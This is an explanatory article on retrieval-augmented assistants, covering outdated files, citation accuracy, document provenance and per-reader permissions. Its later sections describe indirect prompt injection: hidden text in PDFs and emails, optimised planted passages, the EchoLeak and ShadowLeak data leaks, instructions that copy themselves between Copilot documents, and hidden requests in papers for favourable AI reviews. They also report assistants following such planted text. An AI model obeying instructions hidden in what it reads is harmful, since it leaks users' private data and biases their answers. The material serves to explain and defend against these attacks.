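In ClashEval, GPT-4o answered correctly 90.3% of the time when the document was right and 32.7% of the time when it was wrong. If the document is right half the time, as in that test, GPT-4o would get 61.5% and a model that always followed the document would get 50%. In a well-kept collection where the document is right in 95% of disagreements, GPT-4o would get 87.4% and the other model 95%. But always following the document offers no protection if someone deliberately plants a false file.

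Wu and colleagues tried to better balance a model's own knowledge against the document. They ranked the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document, each against its usual confidence in that situation, and used the answer that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from believing a wrong document fell from 30.4% to 10.7% of all answers, while errors from ignoring a right one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. In a collection with few wrong documents, the improvement would be smaller, and accuracy could even fall.

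*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context was least effective at changing models' answers about facts that change often, which are the facts most likely to need correcting. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect for mostly stable facts about books and films.

A private travel policy is a simpler case, because the model usually can't distinguish the correct figure of $210 from a mistaken $240. It has to rely on the file, so the company has to make sure the file is right.

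### When the old version is still there

Outdated files are a common source of wrong answers, even when no one has added them maliciously. A search for the general hotel limit may return both the $180 and $210 versions because their wording is nearly identical, and similarity scores don't show which one applies.

A contract amendment may replace only part of an earlier document, so keeping only the newest document could lose rules that still apply. *Knowledge Graph RAG* (2026) gives the example of a station whose 2020 contract specified Grade 25 concrete. After later amendments, the station itself needs Grade 40, while separate retaining walls may stay at Grade 30.

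The newer document may also use different words and rank too low to be found. In an example from *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026), an engineer asks whether a security flaw is still unpatched. The search returns the original warning but ranks the release note announcing the fix 420th among 2,300 documents. A short memo that changes "rate A" to $210 could be missed in the same way.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of outdated documents using questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Ordinary keyword search put an outdated document among the top five results 88% of the time, and a current one 87% of the time. Giving newer documents a higher score reduced the figure for outdated documents to 50%, but also reduced the figure for current ones to 70%.

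They then gave models the current passage directly, with or without the outdated one. Each passage had a date, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer the latest information. Every test also included two irrelevant passages. The figures are percentages of answers, and in the remaining cases the model did not commit to an answer.

| Passages | Llama 3.1 70B, right | Llama 3.1 70B, wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B, right | Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong |
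| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current only | 93.0 | 4.3 | 77.2 | 4.1 |
| Current and outdated, most relevant first | 80.8 | 14.6 | 53.7 | 19.9 |
| Current and outdated, newest first | 88.0 | 9.4 | 40.8 | 35.9 |
| Current and outdated, oldest first | 74.4 | 20.1 | 61.7 | 13.4 |

One outdated passage more than tripled Llama's wrong answers when the passages were ordered by relevance. Putting the newest first helped Llama but made Qwen much worse, so developers have to test the order with the model they use.

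These are older models, but newer ones can also fail when the outdated document is the only one they receive. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 real reversals, such as withdrawn medical advice and overruled legal decisions. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. Prompting models to follow the document also raised the share of correct answers overturned, from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model.

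### Dates, labels and reported disagreements

A date on the document was not enough to prevent these errors. Ahmed and colleagues asked models about 50 former rules, each as of two dates, one while the rule applied and one after it had ended. Given only the dates, the models changed their answers little. When the prompt also gave the rule's end date, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

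For the travel policy, "$180, valid until 30 April 2026" is therefore a better label than "uploaded in March 2024". *Knowledge-as-Skill* (2026) describes metadata that records the original source, who last verified the text and the date after which the system should treat it as stale. These labels must be accurate, though. When Ahmed and colleagues ranked newer documents higher, accurate dates reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but with wrong dates the ranking could favour the outdated document.

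The company may also need to record both when a fact takes effect and when the system learns of it, as *5W1H+Which* (2026) recommends. If the new limit applies from 1 May but nobody uploads it until 5 May, an assistant that answers "$180" on 3 May matches its files but misstates the policy. With both dates recorded, an auditor could see why the employee received the wrong figure.

Deleting the old policy at once would create another problem, because employees may still be claiming expenses for April trips. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* describes VersionRAG as storing the sequence of versions and the changes between them, so it can answer from the version a question refers to. The default search can then cover only the current policy, while questions about April trips use the old one.

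If the labels don't settle which version applies, the model should report the disagreement. Sun and colleagues gave models two contradictory passages and checked whether the models recognised both answers as possible. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible. Developers can't assume that a model will mention a conflict unprompted, but they can add a step that compares the retrieved passages before the model answers. For the hotel question, a useful reply would give both limits, name the two files and tell the employee that neither file shows which limit is in force.

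## Can an answer be traced to its source, and a source to its author?

An assistant that names the files behind its answer gives the employee something to check. But if it cites page 4 of the travel policy for the $300 London limit, that page may not give the limit. Or the page may give it, but the model took the figure from its weights and then found a page that agreed. The file also may not be the company's real policy. Each of these problems needs a different test.

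### Does the cited passage support the statement?

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. A system that cited every file after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

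Suppose the assistant answers a question about hotels with three sentences and four citations, after the company has raised its general limit to $210:

| Sentence | Citations | What the cited passages contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The limit in London is $300 a night. | A | A gives this limit |
| Elsewhere it is $210, and more expensive rooms need a manager's approval. | B, C | B gives the limit, C the approval rule |
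| The limit includes breakfast. | D | D lists breakfast prices in the office canteen |

The citations fully support two of the three sentences, so recall is 2/3, or 67%. For precision, A counts because it supports its whole sentence. B and C each support only half of theirs, but both count because together they cover it and neither is enough alone. D doesn't count, so precision is

(1 + 2) / 4 = 75%

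If C did not contain the approval rule, recall would fall to 33% and precision to 25%, because B would no longer be part of complete support. Neither measure tests whether the passages are true, so an answer that faithfully repeats a wrong policy can score 100% on both.

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people judge how four search assistants, including Bing Chat and Perplexity, answered 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because systems that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but often included irrelevant text.

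*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that made such tests cheaper by replacing the human judges with a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT with five retrieved passages had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. When ChatGPT answered without passages and software then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, the answers were almost as accurate, but both citation scores fell to 26.7%. On questions that needed longer explanations, even the best models' answers lacked complete citation support about half the time.

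More recent models still make many such errors when they search the web. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models research questions and had another model check each cited page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the share of cited facts that the pages supported ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers let models search more, by raising the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, this share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

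Other benchmarks give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) lists citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on a 2025 benchmark. It also lists a citation quality of only 65% for the best system on another benchmark. The scoring rules probably explain part of the difference. Onweller's group counted a fact as unsupported whenever the judging model was uncertain, and applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Citations to uploaded files may also be more reliable, since links can't break and the system has the exact text the model read.

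Software can prevent invented quotations by taking the quoted words directly from the source document. Anthropic's Citations feature for developers, which Onweller and colleagues describe, returns the exact character positions of the cited text, so a product can show the user that passage. The passage may still be irrelevant to the answer.

### Did the model use the passage it cites?

A citation can be correct even if the model ignored the cited passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the document was in the model's context, supports the statement and causally affected it. If a model answers from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for a document that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation, and the resulting answer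 looks the same as one with a faithful citation.

For an employee who only wants to know the hotel limit, a correct citation may be enough. Faithfulness matters more when the file changes, because a model that answered from memory may keep giving the old figure. It also matters when someone relies on the citation to explain a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes how a model can cite a real, accurate legal authority that its verdict does not depend on. A lawyer might then spend time challenging that authority, even though removing it would not change the verdict.

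To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat's group took short statements that Command R+ had cited, appended them to other documents and asked the questions again. The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when the document was random and 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. This is weak evidence of how often citations are unfaithful in normal use, because the test used planted text and a relevant document that now contains the statement may be reasonable to cite.

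Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. Like Longpre and colleagues, they changed a fact in the retrieved passages, here a number, and asked the question again. They counted a claim as coming from memory if the model still gave the original number.

Among claims with a clear result, the share that came from memory rose from 1.2% for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and was 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the largest Qwen model, the share was 8.5% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 17.6% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. In the four models with at least 3 billion weights, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages.

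Small mistakes in such a test can distort the result. At first the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be using its memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

This problem probably affects private documents less, because a model has usually never seen them in training. For a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, 13.2% of the claims it could also make without any passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of its other claims.

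The automatic check for whether a passage implies a claim did no better than chance at identifying claims that a model had made from memory. Abbas and colleagues blame this on post-rationalisation, since a model that looks for a passage agreeing with its claim will pass a test of agreement. That is a good argument about normal use, but it doesn't fully explain their result, because they had removed the remembered number from every passage. The checker was therefore also missing plain contradictions, which ordinary software would have caught by searching the cited passage for the number.

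### Removing passages to see what changes

ContextCite is a method for finding which parts of the context led to an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the context and measure how probable the original answer remains each time. They then fit a simple model to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ, summed over the sentences i

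Here p is the probability of the original answer, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is still in the context and 0 if it isn't, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is sentence i's score. Usually only a few sentences matter, so the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which lets it work with few trials. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

Suppose the model gives "$300" a probability of 95% when the context includes the London sentence and 5% when it doesn't, whatever else the context contains. The left side of the formula is then about 2.9 with the sentence and −2.9 without it, so the sentence has a weight of about 5.9. A sentence about train tickets would have a weight near zero.

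ContextCite can also identify a passage that the model misread. If the model answers "$300" for Paris because it confused the Paris and London lines of a table, no passage supports the answer, but removing the London line will make that answer less probable. When a command planted in the context had changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the command as the most influential part of the context over 95% of the time.

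It was much less useful for detecting answers from memory. Abbas's group ran it on the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and measured how well it separated claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. The score was 0.507, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample included only 35 claims from memory, but there is a plausible reason for the failure. Removing a page that gives the London limit hardly affects the answer if another page also gives it or the model has memorized it. Changing the number instead makes the file conflict with the model's memory, so the answer has to follow one or the other.

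The most successful signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed number with and without the passages. They scored about 0.79 on average, but mainly detected whether the model already knew the fact. Of the 220 claims that the Qwen model could make unaided, 191 still followed the altered passage. A product that warned users about claims from memory would therefore raise many false alarms. If missing such a claim costs c times as much as a false alarm, warnings are worthwhile only when

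share of warnings that are right > 1 / (1 + c)

If a false warning is as bad as a missed claim, more than half the warnings must be right for them to be worthwhile, and in the best result 45% were. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false warning, a quarter is enough.

Another approach is to look inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes experiments that identify which internal components influence citing. Intervening on those components made a model add missing citations. Like ContextCite, this requires more access than most companies have to a commercial model. But any company can test a sample of important questions by changing a figure in a copy of the file and asking again.

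### Tracing an answer to training text

A model fine-tuned on the policy has no passage in its context to change or remove. The equivalent test would be to train the model again without the policy, but doing this for every document that might explain an answer would cost far too much. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model:

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training text, z′ is the question with its answer, ∇L is the gradient that training uses, and the matrix H describes the curvature of the training loss. Roughly, a text scores high if learning it also makes the answer more probable. For a model with 8 billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

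Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced a language model's answers to its training text, which contained 160 billion tokens. Their method was the best at finding texts that made the right answer more probable when the model was trained on them again. But ordinary keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. Many influential texts only reinforced general patterns, such as which names are common or what kind of answer fits a question. The influential texts and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data.

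In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such scores by retraining small models without the relevant text. They studied facts that a model learned from Wikipedia but that a second model, trained without the sentences about them, did not. For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both places, while 66% mentioned just one. For the travel policy, the method might point to a page about London that doesn't mention hotel limits.

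If a company trained its model on hundreds of generated rewrites of the policy, the text that most influenced an answer may be one of those rewrites. The company can then find the original only if it recorded which file each rewrite came from.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching words instead of estimating influence. It was built for the OLMo models of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' full training data, a total of 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system sorts every position in the data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest phrases that the answer shares with the training data, keeps those made up of the least common words, and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

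A match proves that the training data contained those exact words. It doesn't prove that the model learned them from that document or that the document is right, and the researchers warn against drawing either conclusion. The absence of a match proves little, since the model may have learned the fact from a differently worded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows that small changes can stop the method from finding a source. When variables and functions in pieces of code were renamed, OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at finding the original source of any piece longer than 15 tokens.

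Retrieval leaves a much better record than fine-tuning, though it doesn't guarantee faithful citations. The system can log the chunks it placed in the context window, so someone investigating a wrong answer may need to read only five passages. If none of them contains the error, the model either misread them or drew on what it learned in training. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model can search its own training files, but usually not those of the model's maker.

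### Is the document what it claims to be?

Even a perfect citation only leads back to a file. To find out where the file came from, an investigator needs the information that the system saved when someone uploaded it. For the travel policy, the index might store this with every chunk:

| Record | Example | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploader | An account in the personnel department | Who added the file, but not who wrote it |
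| Upload date | 5 May 2026 | When the system could first use the file |
| Hash of the original | A fingerprint of 64 characters | Whether the stored file has changed since |
| Signature | Valid, from the head of personnel | Who approved this exact file |
| Version | 7, replaces 6 | Which other files it affects |
| Transformations | Text extracted from a PDF, then cut into 24 chunks | Where a copying error could have entered |

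The uploader and the author are often different people. When an employee uploads a supplier's contract or a web page, colleagues may see a name they trust beside a stranger's text. Some designs also use records of a file's origin to restrict what a system may do after reading it.

A hash by itself does not identify anyone, because whoever replaces a file can compute a new one. A digital signature connects the hash h(d) of a document d to a secret key:

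s = Sign(secret key, h(d))

Anyone can check the signature s with the matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures. If the check succeeds, someone with the secret key signed exactly this file. If anyone later changes $300 to $800, the hash changes and the check fails. A certificate from an organisation the company trusts links the public key to a name.

Content credentials are signed statements about a file's history that are attached to the file. They can state, for example, that a certain camera took a photograph and a certain program cropped it, or that an AI model generated the image. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, sets the standard for them. They are best known from pictures and video, but PDFs can include them too. Valid credentials prove that the signer made these statements about this file and that nobody has altered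 it since. A file without credentials may still be authentic, because many programs don't create them and others remove them when they save a copy.

Neither method covers the text that the model reads. The signature applies to the original PDF, but the software that extracts and divides its text produces new, unsigned data. The system therefore has to check the signature at upload, save the result and protect the index against later changes. The software can still misread a PDF that has a valid signature, for example by reading a 3 as an 8.

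An authentic document can be false or out of date, or contain hostile text. If the head of personnel signs a policy with a typing error in the London limit, the signature is still valid even though the limit is wrong. A real supplier can send a signed invoice with a hidden sentence meant for an AI system, and the signature covers that sentence too. The signature can help investigators find whoever is responsible, but it doesn't stop the model from reading the sentence.

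*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 studies of attacks, defences and tests. In 42 of the 64 studies of attacks, the attacker mainly works by placing harmful content in the document collection. Only 4 of the 56 studies of defences focus on protecting the collection, for example by checking where documents come from.

### Who may read each chunk?

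Suppose the personnel department uploads a salary review that only five managers may open. Another employee asks the company's assistant how pay in her team is set. The assistant searches the whole index, finds a closely matching chunk of the review and places it in the context window. Its answer mentions a colleague's salary. The file's permissions still worked, and the employee never opened it, but the index contained a copy of the text without those permissions.

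To prevent this, every chunk needs the permissions of its file, and the system has to apply them for the person asking. If D is the set of all chunks and u is the user, the search should cover only

Dᵤ = the chunks in D that u may read

and select the best k from those. Filtering after the search is less reliable. If three of the five best chunks are confidential, removing them leaves only two, although the next three might have been both useful and permitted. Instructing the model to keep the salaries secret is weaker still, because it has already received them and may reveal them in response to a differently worded question.

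Permissions must also apply to everything the system makes from a file. A saved answer to a manager's question may contain a salary, so the system can't reuse it for everyone who asks the same question. Summaries of the review need the same protection, and even a file name such as "Planned redundancies, Leeds" can reveal a secret. If the index copied permissions at upload and never updated them, a manager who moved to another department could still get answers from the review.

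Embeddings need protection too, because they preserve much of a text's meaning and an attacker can train a model to turn them back into text. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists this attack as embedding inversion. A company that keeps a salary review on a secure server but sends its embeddings to a less secure one may expose what the review says.

Weights can't apply different permissions to different readers. Nothing in p(y | x; θ′) identifies who is asking, so every user of a model fine-tuned on the salary review gets answers from the same θ′. The company can train the model to refuse questions about salaries, but the information stays in the weights, and managers who are allowed to see it would get refusals too.

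Separate adapters partly solve this. The company could train one on the salary review and switch it on only for the five managers. This works for a few groups, but permissions usually overlap. Ten restricted folders, each with its own list of readers, allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. The company would have to train an adapter for each combination in use, or switch on several at once and test whether they interfere. A retrieval system can serve all 1,024 combinations from one index.

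## Why do models follow instructions hidden in documents?

Suppose a hotel chain sends the company its price list as a PDF. An employee uploads it and asks the assistant which London hotels cost less than $300 a night. The PDF also contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to recommend this chain above all others. If the assistant follows it, the chain has influenced the answer without using the assistant, and the employee has no reason to suspect it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Someone places an instruction in content that a model reads for a user, and the model follows it against the user's wishes. A valid signature and the right permissions would not prevent this.

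### One sequence of tokens

The price list reaches the model in the same sequence of tokens as the question and the product maker's instructions, and even the markers between them are tokens in that sequence. Each layer of the model applies the same weights to every token, whether it came from the product maker or a stranger's PDF. Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in the sequence itself gives some text authority over the rest. The model has to learn in training to give text after one marker priority over text after another. It learns this as a tendency, which the wording of a document can outweigh.

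Databases once had a similar weakness. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that a database never runs a customer's name, for example, as a command. But ordinary language has no fixed format that a program could check, as Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in a file would make it less useful. An employee who uploads an expense form and asks the assistant to fill it in wants the model to follow the form's directions about dates and currencies. The travel policy is also full of commands, such as to ask a manager before booking an expensive room. The model has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, often from little more than their wording.

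Early research on prompt injection mostly concerned users who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an outsider could inject instructions by placing them where a system was likely to retrieve them. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built with GPT-4. In the Edge browser, Bing Chat could read the page a user had open, and even instructions on that page that the user could not see affected its answers.

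The researchers listed other routes, including emails, images and text that a victim copies from a website into a chat. The possible results included stolen data, biased summaries, fraud, and instructions that spread from one user's assistant to another's. They also noticed that an attacker might only need to state a goal, because the model could work out the details. They showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

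### What an attack needs

For an attack to succeed, the system has to take in the text, the search has to return it, the model has to follow it, and following it has to have an effect that the attacker wants. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(taken in) · P(returned) · P(followed) · P(effect)

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. With invented values of 0.7, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.5, this comes to 0.00175, or about 1 in 570. That sounds reassuring, but an attacker who sends the same email to 20,000 people would succeed about 35 times. And if an employee uploads a file that fits in the context window, the system loads all of it. P(returned) is then 1, and the chance rises to about 1 in 57.

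Whether a system takes in a hidden instruction depends on how it extracts text. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) made a fake council web page about bin collections and put six instructions for AI assistants in different parts of it. The extraction software dropped two of them, one in a code comment and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, because the software kept the words and ignored the styling that hid most of them.

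Other software keeps the image descriptions. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) tested five hiding places with open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which followed instructions in image descriptions 27.8% of the time. Removing hidden elements before indexing reduced the average for all five hiding places from 24.9% to 13.1%. Adding their other defences, which included deleting invisible characters and requiring a citation for every sentence, lowered it to 4.7%. About half the remaining failures came from commands in the visible text, which a search for hidden elements would miss.

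Getting malicious text retrieved is harder than it may seem. If an employee asks about London hotels, a sentence about sending files to a stranger scores low, and many real passages rank above it. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 standard search collections. The search never returned ordinary malicious text in response to natural questions, but it returned the text nearly every time when the researchers added a short passage optimised to match an expected question. This method worked with eight embedding models and did not require access to the models' weights or to the other documents in the collection. In one test, a single planted email made a system built on GPT-4o send out secret login keys in over 80% of trials.

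Many earlier experiments skipped this step by placing the hostile text directly in the model's context. Their success rates may be too high for an assistant that searches a large collection, but they are a fair guide to what happens when an employee uploads one file. The optimised text also has to match particular questions, so the attacker must guess what people will ask, which isn't difficult for a travel policy.

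Converting a document to plain text can make a model more likely to follow a hidden instruction. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise 100 web pages that contained real injected instructions. The models followed the instructions 3.9% of the time when they received plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received the page's code, which shows when an element is hidden. The rate for code is slightly too low, because the code was too long for some models and about a fifth of those attempts failed. But a third format, which recorded the page as a browser displays it, also gave 1.1%, with far fewer failures. Information about what is hidden therefore probably helps models resist these instructions, but most retrieval systems discard it when they extract the text.

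The effect of an injected instruction depends on what the system can do. An assistant that only writes answers might recommend the wrong hotel, while one that can send emails or edit files could do far more damage. Some assistants also save notes for later conversations, and Greshake's group warned that an instruction copied into those notes could keep working after the original document was gone.

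### Text that a reader can't see

A PDF holds instructions for drawing characters and pictures on a page, and the text that software extracts from it can differ from what the page shows. A scanned contract, for example, is usually a picture with a layer of recognised text behind it. That layer lets people search the contract, copy from it and hear it through a screen reader. But someone can add a line to the layer without changing how the printed page looks.

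A model can read instructions in white or tiny letters that a person would miss. According to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document to Microsoft's Copilot assistant, so the model receives this text in the same form as the rest.

A simple check is to compare what a person sees with what the model receives. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes software that recognises the text in an image of the page and compares it with the text extracted from the file. Any sentence that appears only in the extracted text deserves a closer look. Giving the model the image instead would bypass the text layer, but Greshake's group had already shown that images can carry instructions too.

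The best evidence that models read and follow hidden instructions in everyday use comes from peer review for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Reviewers could agree not to use language models. To catch those who broke the agreement, the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, asking for two particular phrases in the review. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so a human reviewer would almost never write both by chance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method caught 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews, even though it was public knowledge for most of the review period.

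In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. That rate is a poor predictor of how often models would follow more harmful instructions, because adding a phrase to a review is harmless and fits the reviewer's request, whereas a model has good reasons to refuse to send private data to a stranger.

Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some human reviewers found them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist, saw the text after converting a paper from PDF to Word, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He assumed its authors had added the text and initially rejected the paper, then found similar text in a second one. Hidden text does not reveal who added it, but a digital signature on the authors' original PDF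 would have shown Auer that someone had changed the file.

### Obeying a command or enlarging the task

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested several kinds of hidden requests at once. Two versions of an algebra quiz looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of one version also contained requests for the AI system to identify itself, provide a cryptographic signature, and repeat a phrase from a film, along with a sixth algebra problem. Howard gave each version to Claude and OpenAI's Codex in a new session and asked for a complete answer sheet.

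With the ordinary quiz, both assistants solved only the visible problems. With the altered one, neither visibly complied with the requests for an identity, a signature or the film phrase, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude wrote that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it was treating embedded notes for AI systems as content, not as instructions, but then solved the sixth problem.

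There was only one run for each assistant and version, so the results can't show how often this happens. Even if both assistants had the same chance of solving the hidden problem, two successes in two runs would be compatible with a chance as low as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. Howard also couldn't control how the assistants processed the PDF.

Still, the experiment separates commands unrelated to the user's task from additions to that task, which people often treat as the same thing. The request for a signature had nothing to do with the quiz, and both assistants handled it well. The sixth problem enlarged the task, but it looked like part of the work the user had requested and did not ask the assistants to disobey anyone.

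Hidden instructions in forms and checklists can look like ordinary items. If an employee asks an assistant to complete every item in a supplier's registration form, the form could include a hidden item requesting the names of everyone who can approve payments. A filter that looks for commands to ignore earlier instructions would not flag it. The employee approved only the items visible on the page, but the model has no simple way to distinguish those from the hidden one.

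Solving the sixth problem was not clearly a mistake, though. Faulty PDFs are common, and a teacher whose software had dropped a question from the page would want to know. Claude's note gave the user a chance to notice the discrepancy. If a registration form contained a hidden item, the safest assistant would ask the user before filling it in. Filling it in and explaining where it came from would be less safe, but filling it in without comment would be more dangerous still.

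### Demonstrations in commercial products

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could steal private data by sending an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, the search returned the email along with internal documents. Copilot followed the email's instructions, and its answer caused private information to go to an outside server. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

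Copilot couldn't send emails in this setting. It could only write an answer, but the software that displayed the answer automatically contacted the outside server. EchoLeak therefore completed all four steps in a widely used product, and showed that an assistant can leak data even without obvious powers to act. Microsoft had several safeguards, including a filter for injected instructions, and the researchers got past each of them.

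Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind, in the sense that it affected a real product. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

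In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches many sources before it writes a report. They used a hidden instruction in an email to make the tool send private data to an outside website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's computer, so a company that monitored its own network might not have seen it. OpenAI fixed the problem in August 2025.

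Injected instructions can also spread. Håkon Måløy found that Copilot in Word could copy them from one document to the next. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) gives the example of an employee who uses a market analysis from a compromised website as a source for a financial report. Hidden text in the analysis makes Copilot change figures in the report and copy the hidden text into it. When a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, the same thing can happen again without the original file.

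A trusted employee wrote the report in good faith, so records of who uploaded it offer little protection. A filter that blocks only outside documents would let it through.

How far such text would spread depends on how people reuse documents. Let m be the average number of new documents that employees write with Copilot from each affected one, and q the chance that Copilot copies the hidden text each time. The number of newly affected documents grows from one round to the next if

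m · q > 1

With m = 3 and q = 0.4, for example, each round would affect 20% more documents than the last. Måløy did not publish a value for q, and many office documents never serve as a source for anything else. A widely used template would spread hidden instructions much more effectively than a one-off memo.

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. A new version of Copilot's editing feature went live on 3 April and stopped the original attack, but on 9 April he reproduced the behaviour with a different task. On 14 July, Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to GPT-5.5. The next day, Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the newer GPT-5.6. He published his findings on 28 July, 144 days after his first report, when no complete fix was available. He described the general mechanism but withheld the text that made it work. Like EchoLeak, this was a researcher's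 demonstration rather than an outbreak.

### Attempts by people with something to gain

People have also hidden instructions in documents for their own benefit. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden requests for favourable reviews in 17 research papers from 14 universities in eight countries (Price, 2025, *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity*). The papers were on arXiv, a server that publishes papers before peer review, and Lin found 18 such papers there. Most of them simply requested praise or acceptance, but three outlined the review in detail, including which minor weaknesses to mention.

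One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe because a real trap would use a neutral instruction that didn't benefit the author, as ICML's later did. Many of the hidden requests were nearly identical, which suggests authors copied them from one another.

Lin's count is a minimum, since authors could have hidden instructions in the version they sent to a conference and removed them before publishing the paper. Nobody knows whether the hidden instructions earned any of the 18 papers a better review. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that hidden instructions have raised the scores AI reviewers give in controlled studies. In Lin's tests, they had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

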